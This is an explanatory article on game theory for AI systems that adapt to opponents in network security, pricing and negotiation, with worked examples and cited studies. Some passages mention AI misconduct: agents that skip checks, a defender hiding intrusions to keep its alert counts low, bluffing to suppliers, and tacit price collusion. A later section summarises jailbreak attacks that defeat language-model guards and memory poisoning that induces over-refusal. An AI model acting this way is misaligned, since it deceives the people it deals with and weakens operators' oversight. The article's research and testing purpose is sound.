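# Adaptive and strategic behaviour of AI systems facing opponents in security and markets

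## Games, opponents and what it means to adapt

An AI system behaves strategically when it takes account of what others will do. An opponent is any other party, human or machine, whose choices affect the system's results and who may respond to the system's own choices. The word covers business rivals and negotiating partners as well as enemies. A system adapts when it changes its strategy because of what it has observed of an opponent. The subject now has practical importance because AI systems defend computer networks, set prices and bargain, and their opponents can adapt too. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended.

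An AI system that defends a company's network reads logs and alerts, and it can cut off a machine, cancel a password or move sensitive files. An intruder sees little of this directly, but notices when a connection drops or a password stops working, and can then slow down, pick another target or wait. An online seller's rivals see more, since they can read its posted prices within minutes, and they can change their own prices or delivery terms in reply. They cannot see the seller's costs or the rule that sets its prices, but they may infer part of that rule by changing one of their own prices and watching how the seller responds. In either case, a rule that worked last month can fail because an opponent has figured it out.

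### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, such as a seller's profit or the damage a defender avoids. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. A player with a pure strategy always chooses the same action in the same situation, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities. A fixed strategy does not depend on what the particular opponent has done, but it can be mixed. For example, a defender who inspects a random tenth of the machines every night is following a fixed strategy, even though the selection varies from night to night.

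Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through completely. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Own move | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

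A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. A player who keeps to this mix averages 0 against every opponent, including one who plays rock too often.

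So a player who has noticed the bias can switch from the equilibrium mix to constant paper and gain 0.25 a round on average. But constant paper is easy to notice, and an opponent who responds with constant scissors wins 1 every round. Each of those rounds cancels the average gain from four earlier ones. Every adapting player has to weigh what it can win by exploiting an opponent against what it could lose if the opponent exploits it in return.

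Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both can gain or both can lose. The contest between defender and intruder is close to zero-sum, although both may prefer a quiet stalemate to a shutdown of the whole network. Pricing is general-sum, since two sellers can both earn more when prices are high, at their customers' expense. The difference affects how safely a player can rely on an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, and a player can safely use its strategy from one equilibrium against an opponent using a strategy from another (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*). In a general-sum game, an equilibrium strategy may do badly if the opponent is playing its part in a different equilibrium.

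A player can adapt to an opponent only in a repeated game, where the same players play the same game many times. Each can then react to past moves and build an opponent model, an estimate of how the other will act and why. Counting moves, the obvious way to start, can mislead because it ignores their order. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. The frequencies look like the equilibrium mix, but anyone who spots the order wins every round. The biased opponent above might likewise be repeating the cycle rock, rock, paper, scissors. A player who only counted moves would settle on paper and earn 0.25 a round, while a player who found the cycle would earn 1.

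An opponent can learn the pattern in how a player adapts. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of tests for learning agents that interact, includes an opponent that always plays the best response to the other player's previous move. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can beat it by playing rock, which it will answer with paper on the next move, and then playing scissors. When both sides adapt, the outcome depends on how they do it. In fictitious play, an old and simple method, each player best-responds to the other's average behaviour so far. These averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but Cloud and colleagues show that in rock-paper-scissors they circle the equilibrium and approach it slowly.

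### Exploitability and regret

Two measures recur in tests of strategic play. Exploitability is a property of a strategy and needs no actual opponent. Write u(x, y) for the average payoff of strategy x against strategy y, and v for the value of the game. Then

exploitability(x) = v − [minimum over y of u(x, y)]

This is how much a best-responding opponent can win from x beyond the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, so the equilibrium mix has an exploitability of 0, the rock-heavy mix 0.25, and always playing paper 1. The formula is meant for zero-sum games. In a pricing contest, a rival might have to ruin itself to hurt a seller as much as possible, and a worst case of that kind is a poor forecast of what the rival will do.

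Regret, by contrast, looks back at one particular run of play. If the player chose actions a₁, a₂ and so on over T rounds while the opponent chose b₁, b₂ and so on, then

regret(T) = [maximum over a of Σ u(a, bₜ)] − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

with both sums running over all T rounds. It is the gap between what the best single fixed action would have earned against the same opponent moves and what the player did earn. Over 100 rounds against the rock-heavy mix, constant paper earns 25 on average and the equilibrium mix earns 0, so the equilibrium player's regret is about 25.

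Measuring regret "against the same opponent moves" can mislead when the opponent adapts. Suppose that after 20 rounds the opponent starts to play whatever beats the constant move it has been facing. A player who sticks to paper earns about 5 in the opening and then loses 80 rounds to scissors, for a total of −75. Constant rock would have earned +80 against that same record of moves, so the regret is 155. But if the player had actually stuck to rock, the opponent would have switched to paper, and the player would have scored −80, slightly worse than −75.

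Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, made this objection in general form. Standard regret imagines a player who secretly plays one sequence while the opponent reacts to another. It can even reward bad learning, since an algorithm may keep its regret low by provoking the opponent into moves against which every alternative looks equally poor. Their replacement, policy regret, compares the player's result with what a fixed course of action would have earned given the opponent's reactions to that course. In the example, policy regret measured against the three constant moves is zero, because paper was the least bad of them. (The equilibrium mix would have earned 0, which is a reminder that the answer depends on which alternatives one admits.)

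Policy regret is harder to keep small. Arora and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee that its policy regret per round shrinks toward zero against an opponent with unlimited memory. The proof needs only an opponent who punishes one particular opening move forever. Against an opponent who remembers a limited number of rounds, their remedy is to repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory before judging it. For the online seller, this means leaving a trial price up until rivals have finished reacting. A test that scores a system on regret should therefore state which kind of regret it uses.

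### How an AI system adapts

Most of the systems in recent tests are LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, and what it learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can act as well as answer. A surrounding program gives the model a description of the situation, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) describes the model as the reasoning core of a larger system. Much of an agent's capacity to adapt depends on the rest of that system, so two agents built on the same model can differ in how well they adapt.

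A model can adapt most quickly through its context, the text it receives at one time. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), models played ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and each new prompt restated the rules and listed both players' choices and earnings so far. A model can act on such a history in its next move. Because its weights do not change, the history can bring out an ability the model already has but can hardly supply one it lacks. Space in the context is limited, so old material competes with new. Whatever the model worked out is lost when the encounter ends, unless it is saved.

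With stored memory, the agent or a second model writes notes after each encounter, and the program puts them into the agent's context for the next one. *From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against opponents whose scripted strategies had exploitable weaknesses. The score was rounds won minus rounds lost. Without memory, the playing model averaged 0.43 per match over five matches. With notes of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), written by a model trained for the purpose, it averaged 3.28. With the complete record of earlier matches pasted in, it averaged only 0.02, less than with no memory, so the benefit came from selecting information rather than from the amount provided.

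Notes about one opponent can be misleading against the next. In Cai and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors test, the average result was 2.56 after five matches against a different opponent, compared with 5.22 after five against the same one. In their poker test, even practice against a different opponent helped, perhaps because some lessons of poker hold against most players. But poker winnings fell from 2.03 chips a game to 1.21 when the opponent changed every two games, and to 1.25 when the opponent had a memory of its own. In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), carrying over notes from the previous session appeared to help GPT-5.4 but to hurt Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.6, though with ten paired sessions per model none of the differences was statistically significant.

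Retraining changes the model's weights. It can build skills that notes could not convey, and the result persists without taking up any context. It also takes more computation, requires access to the weights, and can damage performance on one task while improving another. How fast it works depends on the system. A small pricing program that keeps a table of expected profits can update it after every sale. A large model usually needs batches of scored attempts, and the strongest pre-LLM poker programs learned by playing against themselves before they faced any opponent.

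In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared adapting an agent's context with adapting its weights, on 109 tasks in coding, databases, everyday applications and a simulated laboratory. They used a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Keeping past attempts in the context (a stored memory of raw transcripts, in the terms above) raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. The better of two retraining methods reached 37.0% on its own, and the other fell slightly below the starting point. The best combination of context and retraining reached 51.6%.

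None of those tasks had an opponent, so the figures show what each channel can carry but little about how well it would work against someone trying to defeat it. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a comparison on an adversarial task in which retraining beat context. Their retraining also used sixteen fresh attempts at the same task at a time, and a live intruder does not start over sixteen times. As a side effect, agents with past attempts in their context often skipped checks on the current task, and in the database tasks they increasingly submitted answers without querying the database first. This shortcut is mostly harmless while the environment stays the same, but it could be harmful against an opponent who has changed since the last encounter.

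### Tactics, goals and rules

All of these changes are, or should be, changes of tactics, meaning different moves toward the same goal under the same rules. The goal is the outcome the operator wants, and the rules are the limits that law, contract or the operator's instructions place on how the system may pursue it. A network defender that shifts its monitoring after the intruder moves has changed tactics. If it starts trying to keep the count of open alerts low, and lets intrusions go unreported to do so, its goal has changed. If it breaks into the computer the attack seemed to come from, it has kept its goal but broken a rule. Similarly, a seller that answers a rival's price cut with one of its own has changed tactics. It breaks a rule if it writes to the rival to agree on a price, and its goal has changed if it gives up its owner's profit to drive the rival out.

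Designers can leave only some of this open to change. In *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark of trade negotiation, the outcome of each episode updates an agent's memory, its profiles of the other parties and its guidance on strategy. A partner who fails to deliver gets a lower reliability rating, and the agent then plans to trade with others. The underlying model, the prompt templates and the rules that decide whether a trade is valid all stay fixed.

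Such a design protects only the rules that the software enforces. An instruction in the prompt not to deceive suppliers works only when the model follows it, and any of the routes of adaptation can make the model less likely to do so. A saved note that bluffing about a rival offer worked last time can lead the agent to bluff again in the next negotiation. Retraining on profit alone reinforces whatever raised profit, including a lie that nobody caught.

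If someone logs an agent's actions and messages, a tester can check them for broken rules. A changed goal is harder to establish, because the same move can serve several goals. An agent that prices below cost may be investing in future customers or starting a campaign against a competitor. To tell which, a tester has to construct a situation in which the two goals lead to different moves, such as one where the competitor has already left the market and the low price no longer earns anything.

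## Deciding whether the setting needs a system that adapts

Whether a system should adapt depends first on the game it is in, and an operator can settle much of the question before building anything. The simplest option is a fixed strategy that no opponent can beat. If the operator can compute one, adapting only adds winnings against weak opponents. If not, the next option is to randomise, so that opponents learn much less by watching. Adaptation comes last because a system that responds to its opponent also gives the opponent a way to influence it.

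### When a fixed strategy is enough

The case for not adapting rests on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions. With payoffs u(x, y) and game value v as before,

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v

The left side is what a player can guarantee if it chooses its mixed strategy first and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. The right side is what the player gets if the opponent chooses first. Since the two are equal, the player does no worse by choosing first. It can even publish its probabilities, as long as the result of each random draw stays secret.

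Suppose a defender can guard one of two servers each night and an intruder attacks one of them. An attack on a guarded server achieves nothing. If the attacked server is unguarded, the defender loses 3 if it is the customer database and 1 if it is the test server. If the defender guards the database with probability g, its average loss is 3(1 − g) a night when the intruder attacks the database and g when the intruder attacks the test server. The two are equal at g = 3/4, where the defender loses 0.75 a night on average whichever server the intruder attacks, even if the intruder has watched the defender for years.

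The defender misses opportunities as a result. It loses 0.75 a night even to an intruder who attacks the database every time, although guarding the database every night would bring that loss to zero. The strongest poker programs make the same trade-off. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem* that programs which approximate an equilibrium ignore what the opponent did in earlier hands.

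### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem applies only when there are two players with opposed interests and a complete list of their moves, and it is useful in practice only if someone can compute the equilibrium. Few settings outside parlour games meet all these conditions.

In a general-sum game, the opponent is usually not trying to do harm, so a strategy built for the worst case can give up a lot of payoff. Suppose two companies each choose between two data formats every month, and each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Choosing at random guarantees an average of 0.5 a month. But if one company keeps using the same format, the other can notice this and earn 1 a month by using it too. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, by Damer and Gini, proposes an agent that considers its confidence in its prediction of the opponent, with a safety margin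 that sets how much worst-case performance the agent will risk by acting on that prediction.

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy can lose if the others coordinate. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, everyone averages 0 and no one gains by changing alone. But if two of them agree to show the same side, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses 1 a round on average. If the pair always shows heads, the third can notice and do the same, but adapting doesn't help if the pair picks its side each round by a secret shared signal.

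Other games are too large to solve. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) used a simplified version with about 6.45 × 10⁹ states, which treats similar hands as identical. An equilibrium of the simplified game can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit in the real one. Successful programs for the larger no-limit game also depend on this kind of simplification, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that requiring an adaptive player to match a perfect equilibrium is too strict if the fixed alternative is exploitable too.

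A computer network has a more basic problem, since nobody has a full list of the possible moves. The loss of 0.75 a night in the server example holds only for attacks on the two servers in the calculation. If the intruder finds a forgotten third machine, the defender's probabilities do not protect it, and more computing power would not help. A defender that reacts to signs of an intrusion need not have foreseen the route, which is why the trials with active defenders, covered later, matter.

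### Randomising instead of adapting

One way to handle unknown flaws is to assume that every attack succeeds and analyse only timing. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) builds a security game on this assumption. A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server, a password or a cryptographic key. Either can move at any time, at a cost, and whoever moved last controls the resource. Moves are hidden, so a player learns who was in control only by moving. A player's benefit is the share of time it controls the resource minus the cost of its moves per unit of time. Because moves are costly for both players, the game is not zero-sum, and the minimax guarantee does not apply.

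Suppose the defender resets a server exactly every 10 days. An attacker who breaks in and learns when the last reset happened can predict every later reset and break in again just after each one. The defender then controls the server for almost none of the time, despite the effort of resetting it.

Now suppose the resets come at random, with exponentially distributed gaps that average 10 days. This distribution has no memory. However long ago the last reset was, the chance of another within the next day is always about 9.5%. If the attacker moves every 10 days, the chance that it still holds the server x days after a move is e^(−x/10), and its average share over the interval is

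(1/10) × ∫ from 0 to 10 of e^(−x/10) dx = 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

The defender keeps the other 37%. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that when the defender resets at exponentially distributed intervals, an attacker gains nothing by always learning the time of the last reset. The attacker's best strategy is still to attack at regular intervals or not at all. The table gives the share of time the attacker is in control when both sides move once every 10 days on average.

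| Defender's resets | Attacker has no timing information | Attacker learns the time of the last reset |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Exponential | 63% | 63% |

Randomising leaves the defender 13 percentage points worse off against an attacker who cannot see the resets. van Dijk and colleagues prove that the regular schedule is the best against such an attacker among schedules with independent gaps and the same average rate. The exponential schedule protects against an attacker who can see the resets, so whether to use it depends on what the attacker can observe. Modellers can easily settle that question by assumption. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to FlipIt, has both sides move at regular intervals from a random starting point, partly because this fits routine security checks.

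The 63% figure also depends on the cost of attacking. If an attack costs the equivalent of k days of control, the attacker's best interval against these resets is 10z days, where z solves e^(−z)(1 + z) = 1 − k/10. An interval of 10 days is therefore best when an attack costs about 2.6 days of control. If the cost is one day, the best interval drops to about 5.3 days and the attacker's share rises to about 78%. If the cost is 10 days or more, attacking is not worthwhile.

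A defender can also win by resetting the system often. If an attack costs as much as 2.6 days of control is worth, resetting slightly more often than every 2.6 days makes the attacker better off staying away, even if the resets follow a regular schedule. When resets are random, with exponentially distributed intervals, keeping the attacker out this way is the defender's best policy whenever a reset costs less than about 85% of what an attack costs. van Dijk and colleagues therefore see great promise in virtual machines, which an operator can easily rebuild from a clean copy. For some systems, frequent low-cost resets may be a better investment than an agent that studies the intruder.

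The exponential schedule is not the best random one, because it sometimes places two resets in quick succession. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues added a fixed wait before each random gap, which raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%. When an attack cost 1.5 times as much as a reset, for example, the benefit rose from 0.33 to 0.63. They conjecture that a defender who gets feedback and adapts could do better still. But some defenders get no feedback. Resetting a password, for instance, does not reveal whether anyone had stolen it.

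In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) tested an adaptive player in this game. Their program started without knowing the opponent's strategy and used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. Against a regular schedule, it learned to move immediately after each of the opponent's moves. Against exponential timing, it ended up moving at regular intervals, which a fixed strategy could have done from the start. Oakley and Oprea conclude that defenders need to become adaptive, but only one side adapted in their tests. The results are better evidence that a predictable schedule is dangerous than that an adaptive defender would beat an adaptive attacker.

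Moving-target defence applies the same idea to the system itself by repeatedly changing something the attacker has to prepare for, such as the operating system. Earlier studies disagreed on whether the changes should be random or follow a fixed rotation of dissimilar systems. Winterrose, Carter and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses*, simulated both against attackers that learned over many generations. The defender had four related versions of Linux and a fifth operating system, FreeBSD, that was almost unrelated to them. One policy chose among all five at random, never using the same one twice in a row, while the other rotated through three dissimilar ones in a fixed order. Attackers needed about 25 rounds of investment to prepare for one system, and scored only after succeeding in three consecutive rounds.

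The better policy depended on the length of the contest. Over 75 rounds the fixed rotation was better, because attackers barely had time to prepare for all three systems. Over 100 rounds there was little difference, and over 125 the random policy was better, because an attacker who had prepared for three systems completely defeated the rotation. Attackers also learned to invest heavily in FreeBSD against the rotation, which used it every third round, and to avoid investing in it against the random policy. Longer contests favoured the attackers under both policies, so randomising only slowed them down.

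### What adapting costs

In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues measured how much a player risks when it leaves its equilibrium strategy to exploit an opponent. They observed seven poker programs, typically for five million hands each, modelled each program from the frequency of its actions, and computed a best response to each model. They then played every response against all seven programs. They measured results in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet, per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand.

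The response to A60, a weak program, won 2,170 a hand from A60 but lost between 305 and 701 a hand to each of the other six programs. The responses aimed at those six all lost to A60, even though A60 was one of the easiest programs to exploit. An approximate equilibrium strategy won only 93 a hand from A60 but lost to none of the seven. A best response to the wrong opponent can therefore do worse than a strategy that uses no opponent model.

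A player using the restricted Nash response assumes that the opponent follows a model of its behaviour with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the player most. The player then uses its equilibrium strategy for this modified game. This is the ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

Against the rock-heavy opponent from the first section (half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors), the restricted response is still the equal mix when p is below 2/3. It is one third rock and two thirds paper when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when p is above 8/9.

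| Response | Average gain against the rock-heavy opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0 | 0 |
| One third rock, two thirds paper | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the possible gain with a third of the exposure. Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in poker, where giving up a small part of the gain made the response far less exploitable. They also proved that no strategy can earn more against the model than a restricted response does without being more exploitable.

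A restricted response still accepts some risk. Jeary and Turrini define safe exploitation as trying to exploit an opponent while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed how to do this in a repeated game in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. Some mistakes, such as folding an unbeatable hand in poker, lose value even against an equilibrium player. The player adds up the value of these mistakes, called gifts, and departs from equilibrium only as far as the total would cover the worst possible loss. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move averages 0 against an equal mix of the three moves, so a player can't exploit even a heavily biased opponent without some risk.

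*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that limits its departures from equilibrium in two ways. The agent counts the opponent's actions and ignores a bias until a confidence interval around the observed frequency lies clearly outside the equilibrium range. It then assumes the smallest bias consistent with the data and computes a restricted response. Before using that response, it calculates the most any opponent could win against it. If this exceeds a preset budget, the agent tries a more cautious version. A mistaken opponent model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but the expected loss per hand stays within the budget.

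The agent played 800 hands of Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, against each of 24 scripted opponents. With its exploitability limited to 0.15 chips a hand, it ended up winning 0.21 a hand on average. A perfectly informed best response would have won 1.17. A simpler agent with the same opponent model, which played the full best response half the time and the equilibrium the other half, won 0.23, but at one point it used a strategy with an exploitability of 2.04, almost fourteen times the limit.

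Much of the missing gain was due to the agent's slowness in confirming opponents' errors. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time where an equilibrium player would take it 10% of the time, the agent needs about a thousand observations of that kind of situation to be sure, but it sees only tens in 800 hands. Of 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, the agent acted against one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. An intruder or a negotiating partner will rarely provide so much data. The guarantee also requires a game small enough to search completely. It limits the expected loss per hand, so the total can still grow with every hand.

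Murgoci and colleagues trained a poker agent to recognise weak play from the record of earlier hands. In Leduc hold'em, it stayed close to equilibrium play while winning about 1.0 big blind (the standard betting unit) a hand from weak opponents, compared with about 0.5 for a similar agent without that record. It did about as well against weak strategies it had not met in training. But the weak opponents followed fixed rules and never responded to being exploited, and an operator would be especially reluctant to assume that opponents in security behave this way.

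### How an opponent can steer a learner

An opponent who knows that a system learns can choose moves to influence what it learns. In a two-player zero-sum game, a learner with low regret has some protection. Regret is the gap between the learner's payoff and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves. The learner's equilibrium strategy would have averaged at least v, the value of the game, against any moves the opponent made, so the best single action would have done at least as well. If the learner's regret per round shrinks toward zero, any shortfall of its average payoff below v does too.

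A general-sum game gives no such assurance. Suppose a buyer's system decides every week whether to order from a supplier. The buyer earns 1 if it orders and the product is good, loses 1 if it orders and the product is bad, and earns 0 if it doesn't order. The supplier earns 1 from a good delivery and 3 from a bad one. The buyer uses fictitious play, so it orders as long as the supplier has made at least as many good deliveries as bad ones. If the supplier delivers good products for 50 weeks and bad ones for the next 50, the buyer orders every time.

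After 100 weeks the supplier has earned 200, twice what it would have earned from honest deliveries. The buyer has earned 0 instead of 100, but its regret is also 0, because neither always ordering nor never ordering would have earned more against the same deliveries. Looking only at the last ten deliveries would partly fix this, because the buyer would stop ordering after six bad ones. But a supplier who figured this out could alternate five good weeks with five bad ones, and the buyer would keep ordering.

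*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) analyses such manipulation in general. Under mild conditions, an opponent who knows the game can earn nearly as much against any learner with vanishing regret as it would by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner choose its best response. In the example that amount is 200, because a supplier who openly delivered bad goods half the time would leave the buyer just willing to order. In some games the opponent can earn even more against learners that favour whatever has done best on average so far, as many standard algorithms do. A learner can prevent this extra gain by keeping its swap regret low. Swap regret is a stricter measure of how much better the learner would have done by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used that action.

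Steering also works in zero-sum games if the contest is short or the learner changes too much at once. Li and Huang tested their agent against a decoy opponent that showed a strong bias until the agent had moved to exploit it, then switched to the best response. The decoy worked with or without the loss budget, but the agent lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand without the budget and 0.009 with it.

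### Evidence that fixed systems fail

These risks would be a good reason to avoid adaptation if fixed systems were reliable, but even very strong ones may not be. An early example comes from Go, a two-player zero-sum game with fully known rules. An unbeatable strategy therefore exists, but no one can compute it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, a leading Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It was a poor player by ordinary standards, but it won by leading KataGo into blunders that a good human player would avoid.

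Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Retraining is a form of adaptation, so the Go results are evidence against slow adaptation as well as fixed play. An attacker who can practise in private against the latest version can respond before the defender retrains again.

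Defences of language models have failed in much the same way. Many are filters or instructions meant to stop a model from complying with harmful requests or obeying commands hidden in the material it reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

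In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) directly compare fixed and adaptive attacks. They protected DeepSeek V4 Flash, an openly available model, with Llama Guard 3, a second model that screens for harmful content. The fixed tests used harmful requests written in advance. The adaptive tests used two attack programs that revised their requests based on the defended system's answers. The last column shows results for their own defence, which learns from its failures. All figures are attack success rates.

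| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Learning defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, direct requests | 25.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Fixed, prepared attacks | 25.6% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Adaptive, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 17.8% |
| Adaptive, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 7.8% |

The adaptive attacks are stronger to begin with, as the first column shows, so the raw rates overstate how much the guard's performance fell. A fairer measure is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the guard blocked, which was 89% for direct requests, 20% for X-Teaming and almost zero for AutoDAN-Turbo. Success rates also depended heavily on the model behind the guard. With the same guard in place, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 29.3% of the time against GLM-5.2 and 16.6% against Kimi K3, and the guard had lowered each rate by no more than three points.

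After each episode, the learning defence calls the same model again to judge whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system turns the failure into a general rule, stores it in memory, and retrieves it for similar requests later. The memory starts empty, so some attacks have to succeed before the defence can learn from them. The defence left the agent's ordinary performance unchanged or better on most measures, although the agent's score for harmless tasks on one benchmark fell from 67.3% to 63.1%.

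An opponent can also try to corrupt a growing memory. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which planted experiences compromised self-improving agents across sessions. An attacker might, for example, provoke the defence into storing rules so broad that it refuses legitimate work. The attack programs in Le and colleagues' test tried to get harmful answers out of the system rather than corrupt what it learns.

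A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is only a starting point for testing a defence. The tester should let the attacker see what a real one could see, allow it a stated number of attempts, and repeat the test whenever the defence changes. If the defence learns, the attacker should also be free to behave harmlessly for a while or to attack the defence's memory directly.

### Making the choice

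An operator can check the conditions in order, starting with those that make adaptation unnecessary. The answer may differ for different parts of one system. A network defender might reset servers at random intervals, keep its access rules fixed and adapt only how it investigates alerts. Pricing needs extra care because algorithms that react to rivals can keep prices high without any agreement between sellers, as a later section describes.

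| Condition | Speaks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum, all moves known, equilibrium computable | Fixed equilibrium strategy, usually a mixed one | Wins little from weak opponents |
| Acting often is cheap enough to make attacks unprofitable | Fixed schedule at a high rate | Fails if attacks become cheaper |
| The opponent benefits from predicting the timing or order of moves | Randomised strategy | Can cost something against an opponent who cannot observe it |
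| Encounters are short, or the system rarely learns what the opponent did | Fixed or randomised strategy | Leaves real weaknesses unexploited |
| The best choice depends on what a particular partner or rival does | Adaptive system with a limit on losses | The other side can steer it |
| Opponents can find new moves and keep probing | Adaptive system, retested against adaptive attackers | Learns only after some failures, and from data an opponent can corrupt |

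## Testing whether a model changes its play when its opponent changes

An operator who decides that a system must adapt can easily check whether it does. The simplest test is a repeated game with two or three actions against a scripted opponent. Because the tester wrote the opponent's rule, they can calculate the best response and measure how far the model falls short of it. In a live network or market, the tester has no such benchmark to compare the model against.

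### Building the test

Most testers use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. When the game repeats, the other player can punish a defection later, so cooperation can become worthwhile. The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game, like pricing. Network defence is closer to rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum.

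The opponents should follow known rules. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses thirteen such opponents in its cooperation games, so that every model faces the same behaviour. Almost every test of this kind includes constant cooperation, constant defection and the same few other rules.

| Rule | What the player does |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move |
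| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then always defects |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5, changes it after earning 0 or 1 |
| Forgiver | Cooperates, except right after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected |

The tester changes the opponent's rule partway through the match, for example from tit-for-tat to constant defection, without telling the model. The tester also needs matches in which the rule stays the same, to measure how often the model changes its play anyway.

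A model can't always tell from its opponent's moves that the opponent has switched strategies. As long as both players cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant cooperation all produce the same moves. If a constant defector switches to tit-for-tat, a model that keeps defecting sees only more defections, because tit-for-tat copies it. The model can discover the switch only by cooperating, which loses it 1 point per attempt. The tester should therefore work out beforehand which moves would reveal the switch.

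Models have also trained on a large literature about these games, so a model may reproduce tit-for-tat without reasoning about the payoffs. Testers can check for this by renaming the actions or changing the payoffs. A model that reasons from the payoffs should play as before when only the names change, but should change its play if the new payoffs change the best play.

Finally, the tester has to repeat the match enough times. If a model reacts correctly in 5 matches out of 5, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 48% to 100%. The lower end rises to 83% with 20 out of 20 and to 93% with 50 out of 50. Only whole matches count as repeats, because the rounds within a match depend on one another.

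### What slow and false reactions cost

If the partner has switched to constant defection, a model that reacts slowly and keeps cooperating loses 1 point a round, because it earns 0 when it could earn 1. If the partner is still willing to cooperate but the model wrongly concludes that it has switched and starts to defect, the model earns 5 points instead of 3 in the first round. Once the partner retaliates and both defect, the model earns 1 point a round instead of 3, a loss of 2 points a round.

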